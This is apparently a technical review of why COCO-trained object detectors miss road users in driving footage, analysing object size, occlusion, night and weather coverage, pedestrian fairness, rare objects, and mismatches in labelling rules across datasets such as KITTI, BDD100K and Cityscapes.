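Becker and colleagues trained each detector at the resolution they tested, so their results don't show how much a team can enlarge the input without retraining the detector. A larger input also makes nearby vehicles bigger, perhaps bigger than any object in the training images. The steady score for large objects on Argoverse-HD suggests this isn't a serious problem up to a width of 1,920 pixels, at least for Faster R-CNN.

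Other methods enlarge only the parts of the frame that matter most. *SimPB++* (2026) crops the region of each camera's image where distant objects usually appear. *FOVEA* stretches the image around objects found in the previous frame. At a width of 960 pixels, this raised the score for small objects from 2.8 to 8.5 but lowered the score for large ones by 2.3 points. However, this method can't use earlier detections to locate a pedestrian the detector hasn't yet found.

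*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from the planner, the software that decides what the vehicle does next. A lightweight detector first runs on a low-resolution frame. The program then adds imaginary objects at different places on the road and checks whether any of them would change the braking decision. It repeats the detection at higher resolution only for the places where an imaginary object would change the decision and for the detections that led to the current decision.

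On three driving datasets, this approach led to the same decision as a high-resolution pass over the whole frame about 98 percent of the time, while using about a quarter of the pixels. The high-resolution pass used a 960-pixel version of the frame, so a pedestrian missed at that resolution doesn't count as an error.

### Photographers' subjects and passing traffic

A photographer usually moves closer, waits or turns the camera until the subject is large and in clear view, while a vehicle camera records whatever is ahead. Lin and colleagues looked for cluttered photos, but the photographers had still chosen what to point the camera at.

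*Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (2019) measures an object's relative size as the square root of its box's share of the image area. The mean is 0.190 for COCO and 0.055 for CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes images. Based on these means and the spread of sizes that the paper reports, the average box covers about 8 percent of the image in COCO and 0.5 percent in CityPersons.

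The COCO figure covers all classes, not just people, so the comparison isn't direct. But *DyRoNet* (2024) also found an average below 1 percent across all eight classes in Argoverse-HD.

COCO also has many small objects. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) found that 43 percent of the boxes in Open Images cover less than 1 percent of the image, and that COCO's sizes are similar. But many COCO photos also have large subjects, which raise the average, and road footage has fewer of them.

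*D²-City* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median area of a person's box is 880 pixels in 720p dashcam videos (normally 1,280 pixels wide) from five Chinese cities. More than half the people are therefore "small" by COCO's limit before any resizing. With the example camera, an adult's box covers 880 pixels at about 34 metres.

Differences in object size may help explain why scores for cars rose on some road datasets while scores for people fell. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that 42 percent of people in COCO are large, compared with 10 percent in BDD100K, while the share of cars that are large is 15 percent in COCO and 30 percent in BDD100K.

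These percentages probably cover only the objects that a detector found, which would leave out many small ones. The percentages for COCO's buses are consistent with a total of 221, but the paper counts 283 buses in the dataset.

Road users also appear in more regular positions in the frame in road footage. On a flat road, with a camera 1.5 metres above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian's feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon at 50 metres and 15 pixels below it at 100 metres. Distant road users therefore appear in a narrow band near the horizon.

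*FOVEA* tested stretching every image in the same way, based on where objects usually appear in Argoverse-HD. This raised the overall score on that dataset from 21.5 to 23.3, but the same stretching lowered the score on BDD100K from 15.1 to 13.7. Where objects usually appear seems to depend on the camera and the roads.

Test sets also differ in how far away their labelled objects are. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) found mostly close objects in KITTI, while Argoverse 2 and ZOD have some boxes beyond 200 metres. A good score on KITTI is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find distant pedestrians. Even Argoverse-HD leaves out the smallest objects. *Towards Streaming Perception* gives its minimum box size as 5 by 15 pixels, and the example adult is 15 pixels tall at about 113 metres.

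### Viewpoint and lens

A camera behind a car's windscreen is only a little lower than a standing photographer's eyes, so camera height alone probably explains little of the loss in footage from ordinary cars. Height may matter more for cameras mounted high on a truck or beside the road. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* attributes the loose bounding boxes from its COCO-trained YOLO26 to high viewpoints, strong perspective, occlusion and objects cut off by the frame, but doesn't measure these causes separately.

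A wide-angle lens has a shorter focal length, so road users look smaller. At half the focal length, the adult at 50 metres would be 17 pixels tall instead of 34. Fisheye lenses also bend straight lines and squeeze objects near the edge. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) simulates fisheye cameras on traffic signal poles, and makes the chance of detection depend on a road user's size in the image. Adding a second camera at the opposite edge of the crosswalk raised sensitivity by 10 to 13 percentage points, assuming the two cameras miss people independently. Teams that use fisheye cameras for close-range views should test them separately from the forward camera.

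### Hidden and cut-off road users

In the videos that Che and colleagues labelled, other objects at least partly hid 45 percent of road users and almost completely hid 17 percent. The edge of the frame cut off part of the road user in only 5.7 percent of boxes, but road users at the edge are often the closest ones, such as a car overtaking in the next lane.

In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues tested seven COCO-trained detectors on 820 pedestrians and estimated how much of each person's body surface was hidden. Detections generally began to fall substantially once more than half the body was hidden, but for RetinaNet the fall began at about 30 percent. Accuracy declined with occlusion whether or not the person's head was visible.

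Two of the detectors, SSD and SSDLite, still found most people who were up to 60 percent hidden, but they also reported roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. Comparisons of detectors on hidden pedestrians should therefore include false positives as well as recall. Many of the images weren't road scenes, and in some the researchers had pasted an object over the person, so the results are better evidence of the trend than of the recall to expect on a road.

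Scores for "heavily occluded" pedestrians are hard to compare across datasets. Under the definitions listed by Gilroy and colleagues, a pedestrian who is 60 percent hidden is heavily occluded in CityPersons but only partially occluded in EuroCity Persons. CityPersons annotators also estimate where the hidden parts are and draw the box around the whole body, so a detector that draws a perfect box around only the visible upper half gets an IoU of 0.50.

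### Size and occlusion on KITTI

Xue and Kim measured both effects on road images in *Granular Analysis of Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022). They ran COCO-trained versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on KITTI without fine-tuning and scored vehicles and humans separately, at an IoU threshold of 0.50. They also altered the images by blurring them or changing their brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. Their tables give no scores for unaltered images. With the mildest blur, the scores were:

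| Images grouped by | Faster R-CNN, vehicles | Faster R-CNN, humans | YOLOv3, vehicles | YOLOv3, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: large | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.448 |
| Size: small | 0.604 | 0.156 | 0.436 | 0.088 |
| Occlusion: visible | 0.686 | 0.312 | 0.507 | 0.224 |
| Occlusion: semi-occluded | 0.530 | 0.099 | 0.430 | 0.052 |
| Occlusion: fully occluded | 0.176 | 0.047 | 0.186 | 0.030 |

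Faster R-CNN scores 20 percent lower on small vehicles than on large ones, but 71 percent lower on small humans than on large ones. Partial occlusion lowers its score by 23 percent for vehicles and 68 percent for humans. Xue and Kim suspect that the detector does worse on humans because they are smaller to begin with, which leaves less room for error in the boxes. That fits the arithmetic above, since "large" and "small" are relative to each class and a large human may still cover fewer pixels than a small car.

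Xue and Kim's scores aren't comparable with AP. They calculated precision and recall for each image, averaged them over the images in a group and took the area under the resulting curve. An image with one pedestrian therefore counts as much as an image with twenty.

They also grouped whole images rather than individual objects. Each object had an occlusion level of 0 (visible), 1 (semi-occluded), 2 (fully occluded) or 3 (cut off by the frame), and they averaged the levels in each image and rounded down. So an image with one visible car and one fully occluded car counts as semi-occluded, although neither car is. This mixing probably makes the differences between groups less clear.

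Xue and Kim conclude that image alterations matter little compared with size and occlusion. Their tables support this for changes in hue and saturation but not for blur. The strongest blur cut Faster R-CNN's score for small vehicles from 0.604 to 0.188, a larger drop than the difference between its scores for small and large vehicles. Both detectors are old. The study also has no KITTI-trained detector for comparison, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from COCO training.

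Size and occlusion are hard to separate in such tests because distant road users are more likely to have something in front of them. Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in their drone images by reducing the resolution of large objects. At half the resolution, recall for these objects fell only from 0.825 to 0.800, while recall for originally small objects enlarged to the same apparent size was 0.710. At a quarter of the resolution, recall was 0.670 for the large objects and 0.419 for the small ones.

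Lost pixels therefore explain only part of the difficulty, and Becker and colleagues suggest that much of the rest comes from occlusion and crowding. If the same is true on the road, a sharper camera or a larger input image will help a detector find some of the distant pedestrians it misses, but not those hidden behind a parked van.

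## Which conditions, places and road users does the training data leave out?

A detector can miss a pedestrian who is close and in full view if its training images contained few people in that light, weather or kind of street. Domain coverage is how fully a dataset represents the conditions, places and road users a detector will encounter.

A detector may score low in some condition because the training data left it out, because the camera records less detail there, or both. The camera records less detail on dark, wet streets, for example, so even a detector trained only on such streets might do badly there. More labelled images can fill a gap in the data but can't restore the missing detail. As with transfer loss, the clearest way to tell the two causes apart is to compare detectors of the same design trained with and without images of that condition.

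### Coverage as a table

A developer can measure coverage by counting the training images for each combination of light, weather, road type, country and kind of road user. BDD100K has labels for three times of day, six kinds of weather, six types of scene and ten classes of object, which makes 1,080 combinations for a single country.

The cells empty quickly as conditions combine. In the 10,000 BDD100K images that Bernotas set aside for testing, 39.3 percent show night, 7.4 percent rain and 0.13 percent fog, and 3.3 percent contain a motorcycle. If these conditions were independent of one another, their shares would multiply:

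| Images showing | Among 10,000 test images | Among 60,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 3,929 | about 23,600 |
| Night and rain | 290 | 1,740 |
| Night, rain and a motorcycle | 10 | 58 |
| Night and fog | 5 | 31 |
| Night, fog and a motorcycle | 0.2 | 1 |

The training column is six times the test column because Bernotas drew both sets at random from the same 70,000 images. The true numbers for motorcycles are probably lower, since many motorcyclists stay home in bad weather. So a dataset can contain many night images, a fair number of rainy ones and hundreds of motorcycles, but almost no motorcycles on rainy nights.

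COCO's labels don't record weather or time of day, so filling in this table for COCO would require labelling its photos again. Much of the evidence on coverage therefore comes from detectors trained or fine-tuned on road footage, where the counts are known.

### Night and weather with broad training data

In August 2026, Bernotas compared five detectors after fine-tuning them on road footage. Each started from its published COCO weights, trained on the 60,000 BDD100K images for up to 100 passes and received images at an input size of 640 pixels. The scores, in mAP, are:

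| Detector | Overall | Small objects | Medium | Large | Daytime | Night | Night minus daytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 29.9 | 12.8 | 34.1 | 52.4 | 31.4 | 26.8 | −4.6 |
| YOLOv12s | 28.7 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 54.4 | 29.5 | 27.0 | −2.5 |
| YOLOv8s | 28.5 | 10.3 | 33.7 | 54.6 | 29.3 | 26.9 | −2.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.5 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 18.6 | −1.3 |
| RetinaNet | 10.5 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 29.6 | 11.1 | 9.8 | −1.3 |

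Each detector scores 1.3 to 4.6 points lower at night than in daytime. This comparison is fairer than one with the overall score, which includes the night images and is only 0.7 to 3.1 points above the night score. The day-night gap is small next to the difference between scores for large and small objects, which is 28 to 44 points.

RT-DETR-L leads by about two points in daylight, but the three newer detectors score almost the same at night. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, RT-DETR-L found more of the labelled objects than YOLOv12s (81 percent against 67 percent), but a smaller share of its boxes was correct (51 percent against 76 percent).

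Bernotas trained each detector only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could come from chance. All five detectors did worse at night, which makes the drop itself more convincing than its exact size.

The two older detectors may also have trained poorly. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of rare objects, reports that the official BDD100K versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet scored 31.0 and 28.6 on BDD100K's validation images. The small input size probably explains part of the difference. RetinaNet's daytime score is only 10.5, so it can't drop many points at night. Its 1.3-point drop is still 12 percent of that score, close to the 15 percent that RT-DETR-L loses.

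The weather results are harder to interpret. They show the change from each detector's overall score:

| Detector | Rain (738 images) | Snow (769 images) | Fog (13 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | −1.8 | −0.9 | −5.7 |
| YOLOv12s | +0.9 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| YOLOv8s | +0.3 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | +0.5 | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| RetinaNet | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

Thirteen images are too few to conclude anything about fog. Snow lowered every score slightly. Rain seems to have made almost no difference, but averaging over classes in mAP may hide a loss.

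All five detectors scored almost zero on trains, and the test set has only 15 trains. If the rainy images contained no trains, and the scoring program skipped absent classes as COCO's does, the average would cover nine classes instead of ten. That alone would raise YOLOv8s's score from 28.5 to 31.7, so its score of 28.8 in rain could hide a loss of about three points.

Light and weather also overlap in the labels. Images labelled "clear" scored 0.6 to 1.1 points below the overall result, probably because people labelling night images can't see clouds and so label many of them "clear". If so, comparing rain with clear weather partly means comparing day with night.

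The rarest types of road aren't always the hardest for detectors. Highways make up a quarter of the images, but every detector scored 2.1 to 4.6 points lower there than overall. Distant vehicles are a more likely cause than missing data. Tunnels appear in only 27 images, yet scores there were 4.8 to 12.3 points higher than overall, perhaps because those images contain few of the harder classes.

Trains are the clearest case of missing data. The 60,000 training images probably contain about 90 trains. COCO has a "train" class, so the detectors had learned to recognize trains before fine-tuning, but they seem to have lost the ability afterwards. Fine-tuning on road footage can reduce the kinds of object a detector recognizes as well as add to them.

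### Training by day and testing at night

Almost 40 percent of Bernotas's training images show night, so the small drop doesn't reveal how a detector without night training would do. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, tested this directly. They trained one copy of Faster R-CNN on 5,000 clear daytime images from BDD100K and gave a second copy 5,000 clear night images as well. Their scores, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, were:

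| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 day | 52.6 | 35.4 | 17.2 |
| 5,000 day and 5,000 night | 51.7 | 41.1 | 10.6 |

Adding night images to the training data raised the night score by 5.7 points, a third of the gap between the day-only detector's day and night scores. The detector trained on both had twice as many images in total, but the extra quantity probably doesn't explain the gain, since its daytime score fell slightly. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that objects are inherently harder to detect at night, although 5,000 night images may also have been too few to learn from.

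*2PCNet* (Kennerley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gain with the same type of detector. On BDD100K's night images, the detector scored 41.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.50 when trained on daytime images and 46.2 when trained on night images. The difference was much smaller in mAP over all ten thresholds (22.1 versus 23.9).

That second pair of scores gives a rough idea of how much training on night images helped Bernotas's detectors. If training the Faster R-CNN on day images alone had lowered its night score by the same 1.8 points, its gap would have been about 3.1 points instead of 1.3. Night training may therefore have removed more than half of the gap. The estimate is rough because Kennerley and colleagues compared training on day alone with training on night alone, while Bernotas's detectors were trained on both.

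Night training added 7.0 points for cars and 7.3 for buses, but only 2.1 for pedestrians and 2.3 for bicycles. A vehicle at night often appears as a pattern of headlights or tail lights, which a detector can learn from examples. An unlit pedestrian may be too dark to make out. If so, collecting more night footage will improve detection least for pedestrians and cyclists, the most vulnerable road users.

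A detector can learn much of what it lacks about night scenes without labelled night images. Kennerley and colleagues trained another version on labelled daytime images, some altered to look like night, and on unlabelled night images. It scored 46.4, as high as the night-trained detector.

*Robust Object Detection via Instance-Level Temporal Cycle Confusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested Faster R-CNN from day to night and from night to day. The day-trained detector scored 17.8 mAP on BDD100K night footage, while the night-trained one scored 19.1 on daytime footage, despite learning from half as many labelled boxes (895,000 compared with 1.82 million). If missing data were the only problem, the night-trained detector should have done worse. This suggests that objects are also harder to detect at night, though the result is not conclusive because the day and night clips show different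 scenes.

Scores can fall further when several conditions change together. Wang and colleagues trained the same design on footage from Waymo's front-left and front-right cameras, which point at an angle to the road, and it scored 10.1 and 8.7 on BDD100K at night. Those tests changed the camera angle, the dataset and often the light at once, and Waymo labels only three classes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of each change.

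The night gap may also depend on the task. *WILDS* (2020) reports tests of models that judge which kinds of object an image contains, without locating them. Models trained on a roughly equal mix of daytime and non-daytime BDD100K images were slightly more accurate on the non-daytime images than on the mix. Deciding whether a street contains any cars is much easier than drawing a close box around each one, so this result doesn't show that detectors would do as well outside daytime.

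Gaps in a test set can mislead as badly as gaps in training data. Of the two detectors Hashemi and colleagues tested, the day-only one was 5.7 points worse at night. It still came out ahead, 46.7 to 46.2, on a test set of 1,000 daytime images and only 100 night ones. When the test set included more real night images, it fell behind, 42.7 to 44.3.

### An unchanged detector in bad weather

All these detectors had some training on road footage. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) instead tested YOLOv8x with its COCO weights unchanged. They used BDD100K's clear daytime images to choose a confidence threshold at which the detector would miss no more than 20 percent of the labelled objects in an average image. At the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night.

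Lowering the confidence threshold separately for each night condition brought the miss rate back to 20 percent, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. It had produced boxes for many of the missing road users, but their confidence scores were too low for a program to tell them from the false ones. A vehicle can't brake for that many false obstacles in every frame, so for practical purposes those road users remain undetected.

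Taylor and colleagues also used DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses just under 20 percent in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. There were far more false boxes per image at night on BDD100K, but the two datasets show different scenes, so this doesn't establish that fog is easier than darkness.

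These results show the loss that a user of a COCO-trained detector would see, but they don't identify its cause. Finding the cause would require training a second YOLOv8x on night and bad-weather footage and testing it on the same images.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report larger losses in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores fell by up to 62.9 percent at night, almost twice the 33 percent that Hashemi and colleagues' day-only detector lost. But even DETR, the least robust of the five, kept an average of 69 percent of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

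The bad-weather images came from ACDC, a different driving dataset, so the cameras, places and labels changed along with the weather. A test on clear daytime images of the same roads would show how much of the drop these other changes caused.

The night and fog results are also uncertain because some classes have few examples. The score averages four classes equally, and the night images contain only 22 trucks, so those trucks determine a quarter of the night score. Mahin and colleagues also found that bad weather affected detection of buses most and cars least. The scarcity of buses in the training images, which contain 51 cars for every bus, may contribute to this difference. But the fog images contain only 23 buses, too few for a reliable comparison.

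### Other countries

Training data may have no class for vehicles that are common in some countries. For example, neither COCO nor BDD100K has a class for auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in India. A COCO-trained detector can only label an auto-rickshaw as something else, such as a car or a motorcycle, or miss it.

Testers usually score only the classes that two datasets share. This leaves out auto-rickshaws, so a detector could miss every one in Delhi without lowering its score.

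*IDD* (2018) introduced a dataset of Indian roads and described how models trained on Cityscapes fail there. These models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One that scored 70 percent on Cityscapes was less accurate in India and often labelled flat ground beside the road as road. The German streets in Cityscapes usually have a kerb or barrier, while dirt or mud can hide the edge of an Indian road.

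Both causes seem to apply to these examples. Auto-rickshaws are missing from the training data, and adding a few thousand labelled examples would probably help a lot. A road edge under mud is inherently harder to locate, since even a person may not be able to say exactly where the road ends.

*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) shows how different Indian traffic can be from COCO's photos. Its 26,646 images come from about 2,800 street cameras in Bengaluru, and 565 students drew 1.8 million boxes on them. That is about 68 vehicles per image, compared with 7.7 objects of all kinds in COCO. Some images probably have more than 100 boxes, the most that standard scoring counts per image.

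The dataset has 14 vehicle classes, including auto-rickshaws and several kinds of van and minibus, and its developers report that training on local images improved detection. But the images come from fixed street cameras rather than cameras on vehicles, so a detector trained on them learns the camera angle as well as the local traffic. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to geography alone.

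The earlier dashcam test from the United Arab Emirates has the same problem. Only a test in a second country, with the same camera and labelling rules, could show whether the country contributed to the many missed pedestrians.

### Children, adults and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets, and all eight missed children significantly more often than adults. The miss rate for children was 20.14% higher on average, apparently in percentage points.

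Children are also smaller than adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. With the camera from the last section, a 1.1-metre child at 46 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 71 metres. Size alone could therefore produce a higher miss rate, even if the training images included plenty of children.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which evaluates eight detectors on images from European cities, takes this objection into account by analysing how the height of a pedestrian's box affects the differences between groups. If the detectors still miss children more often than adults of the same height in pixels, size can't be the whole explanation, and a shortage of children in the training data becomes more plausible.

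Adjusting for size helps to find the cause, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the danger. If a child and an adult look equally tall in the image, the child is closer to the car. For safety, the relevant comparison is between a child and an adult at the same distance, where the detector is more likely to miss the child, whatever the reason.

Findings conflict on whether detectors perform worse on pedestrians with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin, and for men and women. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarizes earlier work that did find a difference by skin tone. In one study, older detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, especially at night, and in another, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were more accurate for people with lighter skin.

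An average over all images could hide a difference that occurs only at night. Testing eight detectors on four datasets takes 32 comparisons for each characteristic, and at the usual 5 percent significance level, one or two would probably look significant by chance even if no difference existed. If the same person appears in many frames, counting each frame as separate evidence also makes a result look more certain than it is.

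At 50 metres, an adult's head is about five pixels tall in the example camera's image, so labellers would struggle to judge skin tone. The people with skin-tone labels are therefore probably closer than average, and the results may not apply to the distant pedestrians whom detectors miss most.

The cause of any difference in miss rates between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people is also uncertain. Darker skin can have less contrast against a night background, which would make a person harder to detect, but darker-skinned people may also be scarce in the training images. Comparing miss rates can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to retrain the same detector on a more balanced set of people and test it again on the same images.

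### Rare objects

Some hazards appear, or are labelled, too rarely for ordinary driving datasets to test for them. In 2022, Li, Chen and colleagues built CODA to fill this gap. It contains 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs, wheelchairs and debris. To qualify, an object had to block the vehicle's path or be about to, and either belong to an unusual class or be an unusual example of a common one.

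Most scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes, too many to search by hand. A program first used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find solid objects above the ground, and marked their positions in the camera image. It then discarded buildings, plants and other background, along with any object that an existing detector recognized. About 10 percent of the scenes remained for people to inspect, and 1,057 of those were selected.

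Li, Chen and colleagues measured average recall, which is recall averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. They avoided average precision because CODA labels only the unusual objects, so a correct box around an ordinary car would have counted as a false positive. RetinaNet's results, in percent, were:

| Trained on | Recall on that dataset | Recall on all CODA objects | CODA, common classes | CODA, unusual classes |
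|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | not applicable |
| BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Waymo | 47.7 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 6.7 |

The 12.8 percent was the best result of any detector tested. The score for all CODA objects ignores class names, so a detector received credit for a box around a traffic cone even if it called the cone a pedestrian. The low recall therefore means the detectors mostly failed to mark these objects at all.

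The main cause here is probably missing data rather than difficult conditions, since only 9 percent of the scenes show night and 4 percent show rain. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are rare in the labels but not on real roads. During training, a detector learns to treat anything without a label as background, so it may learn to ignore cones from footage full of unlabelled ones.

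The selection method also lowered the scores. Because the program removed objects that one detector had recognized, the cars and pedestrians left in the ONCE scenes were disproportionately hard to detect. The BDD100K-trained RetinaNet scored 10.2 percent on that part of CODA, compared with 12.8 percent overall. Its low recall on common classes is therefore a poor guide to how often it would miss an ordinary pedestrian.

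A single labelled example of each class wasn't enough to close the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues tried two methods designed to learn from very few images, and the better one reached an average recall of 6.7 percent when it also had to name the class.

CODA has its own gaps. If rain and darkness occurred independently, only about five of its 1,500 scenes would show a rainy night. Its tests also left out text-prompted detectors such as Grounding DINO, which a developer can prompt to look for traffic cones.

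The tests on CODA also didn't include a COCO-trained detector. COCO labels dogs, chairs and suitcases, which appear in CODA but aren't labelled in BDD100K. However, it has no class for traffic cones, pushchairs or wheelchairs. A COCO-trained detector might therefore detect a dog in the road that a detector trained on driving footage would miss, but still miss a person in a wheelchair.

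## How much of the gap comes from class names and labelling rules?

A COCO-trained detector can lose points on road footage even when its output is correct under COCO's labelling rules, because the scoring program marks that output as wrong wherever the road dataset's rules differ.

Differences in class names and labelling rules probably explain only a few of the 15 to 20 points by which a COCO-trained detector trails one trained on Cityscapes when both are tested on Cityscapes. They matter far more on KITTI, where relabelling the images can change which of two detectors scores higher.

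### One cyclist, two boxes

Suppose a cyclist is crossing the road, and the rider and bicycle together span a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A COCO-trained detector returns a "person" box of 50 by 90 pixels and a "bicycle" box of 100 by 62 pixels, both exactly right under COCO's rules. KITTI labels the same square with a single "cyclist" box. The person box has an IoU of 0.45 with KITTI's box, and the bicycle box has an IoU of 0.62.

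If the tester counts "bicycle" as "cyclist", the bicycle box passes three of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, and the person box is scored as a false pedestrian detection. If the tester counts "person" as "cyclist" instead, the person box passes none of the thresholds.

Class names and labelling rules also differ between road datasets. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cityscapes has separate boxes for the rider and the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages use one box for both but each give it a different name. Waymo's single "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. A "police vehicle" in nuImages could be a car or a motorcycle in Cityscapes.

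### Matching COCO's classes to road classes

This table shows the closest equivalents for COCO's road users and traffic signals:

| COCO | Cityscapes | BDD100K | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | person, rider | pedestrian, rider | pedestrian, person sitting, part of cyclist |
| bicycle | bicycle | bicycle | part of cyclist (no class for parked bicycles) |
| motorcycle | motorcycle | motorcycle | none |
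| car | car | car | car, most vans |
| truck | truck | truck | truck, perhaps some vans |
| bus | bus | bus | none |
| train | train | train | tram |
| traffic light | none | traffic light | none |
| stop sign | none | part of traffic sign | none |

*The Missing Link* (Uijlings, Mensink and Ferrari, 2022) distinguishes four relations between labels. Two labels can mean the same thing, one can include the other, they can overlap, or one can name a part of what the other names. COCO's "stop sign" falls inside BDD100K's "traffic sign", for example, so a detector that finds every stop sign still misses most traffic signs.

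Class names alone often don't show how the labels in two datasets relate. Zhou and colleagues found that an "oven" includes the cooktop in COCO, but is only the front door in Objects365. Uijlings and colleagues tried to identify relations between COCO and BDD100K labels automatically. A method based on a dictionary of word meanings reached 46 percent accuracy, and adding visual comparisons raised this to 53 percent. They used datasets that label every pixel, but the same problem applies to bounding boxes.

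Vans, for example, don't clearly match one COCO class. Uijlings and colleagues treat another dataset's "van" class as part of COCO's "car", but a detector may reasonably call a tall delivery van a truck. COCO's truck labels also seem inconsistent. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the validation photos, the number of trucks fell from 415 to 330, while cars rose from 1,932 to 2,404.

### Dropping, merging and remapping classes

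A tester can drop a class that has no equivalent, merge it into a broader one, or map the detector's class names to the dataset's. Each choice can change the score even when the detector stays the same.

KITTI has 28,742 labelled cars and 2,914 labelled vans. Suppose a detector finds all of them, draws perfect boxes and calls every one a car:

| Treatment of KITTI's vans | Precision for cars | Other effect |
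|---|---|---|
| Delete the van labels | 91% | Every detected van becomes a false car |
| Keep "van" as a separate class | 91% | The van class scores zero and lowers the mean |
| Merge vans into cars | 100% | The score no longer shows whether the detector can tell them apart |
| Mark vans as regions to ignore | 100% | Finding or missing a van has no effect |

Merging works well for vans because a van has the same box under either name. It works less well for KITTI's cyclists, whose boxes include both rider and bicycle. Ignoring cyclists is fairer, but the test then doesn't measure how well the detector finds them. To measure that, a tester can combine the box of each detected person with that of an overlapping bicycle and score the result, although this fails whenever the detector misses the bicycle.

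Deleting the cyclist labels is worse than deleting the van labels. KITTI has 4,709 pedestrians and seated people and 1,627 cyclists, so a detector that correctly finds every person would have a precision of only 74 percent, because the cyclists would count as false positives. This could explain part of the low KITTI score for people in Yang and colleagues' test, but probably not most of it. Losing about a quarter of the detector's COCO score of 43.1 would bring it down to about 32, but it scored 11.9 on KITTI.

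Current datasets still involve such choices. *DrivIng* (2026), which covers three-dimensional detection, merged vans into cars and put cyclists and e-scooters in the "bicycle" class to match another dataset. It dropped animals because there were too few. A detector that missed every e-scooter could still score well on the merged class if cyclists greatly outnumbered e-scooters.

Remapping by name can make the transfer loss look larger than it is. In Zhou and colleagues' Cityscapes test, a program matched each road class to the COCO class with the most similar name. COCO has no equivalent of "rider", so the COCO-trained detector probably scored close to zero on that class. If it scored zero, and the in-domain detector scored its average of 54.6 on riders, leaving riders out would change the comparison as follows:

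COCO-trained: 39.6 × 8 / 7 = 45.3

Transfer loss: 54.6 − 45.3 = 9.3

More than a third of the reported 15.0-point loss could come from one missing class name. The true share depends on the two detectors' scores for riders, which the paper doesn't give.

### Boxes around the visible part or the whole body

Datasets that share class names may still draw boxes differently. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of an object, as do boxes made from Cityscapes outlines. *CityPersons* (2017) describes KITTI's boxes as covering the object's full extent, including any hidden parts.

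Suppose a parked car hides a pedestrian below the waist. The full-body label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible half, 40 by 50 pixels:

IoU = (40 × 50) / (40 × 100) = 0.50

The box barely passes the 0.50 threshold and fails the other nine. At each of those nine, the program counts a false positive and a missed pedestrian, although the detector found the person and drew the box correctly by COCO's rules.

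If the two boxes have the same width, the IoU is simply the visible share of the full box, which *SADet* (2020) calls the visible ratio:

| Visible share of the box | COCO thresholds passed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 of 10 |
| 80% | 7 of 10 |
| 70% | 5 of 10 |
| 60% | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Less than 50% | none |

A road test with full-body labels exaggerates the effect of occlusion on a COCO-trained detector. The reverse mismatch can also lower scores. *Detecting Parts for Action Localization* (2017) describes a detector that drew full-body boxes and lost points against labels that covered only the visible part.

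CityPersons also gives every full-body box the same proportions. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to between the feet, and a program set the width to 0.41 times the height. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall therefore gets a box 41 pixels wide, whatever the pose. If that person stands with legs together and is only 30 pixels wide, a detector's tight box has an IoU of 0.73 with the label and fails half the thresholds, even with the whole body in view.

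### Small objects, crowds and ignore regions

Many tests leave out small or heavily hidden people. *Occluded Pedestrian Detection with Visible IoU and Box Sign Predictor* (2019) describes the usual "reasonable" subset of CityPersons as including only pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and no more than 35 percent hidden. With the example camera from earlier sections, the height limit would exclude every adult beyond 34 metres.

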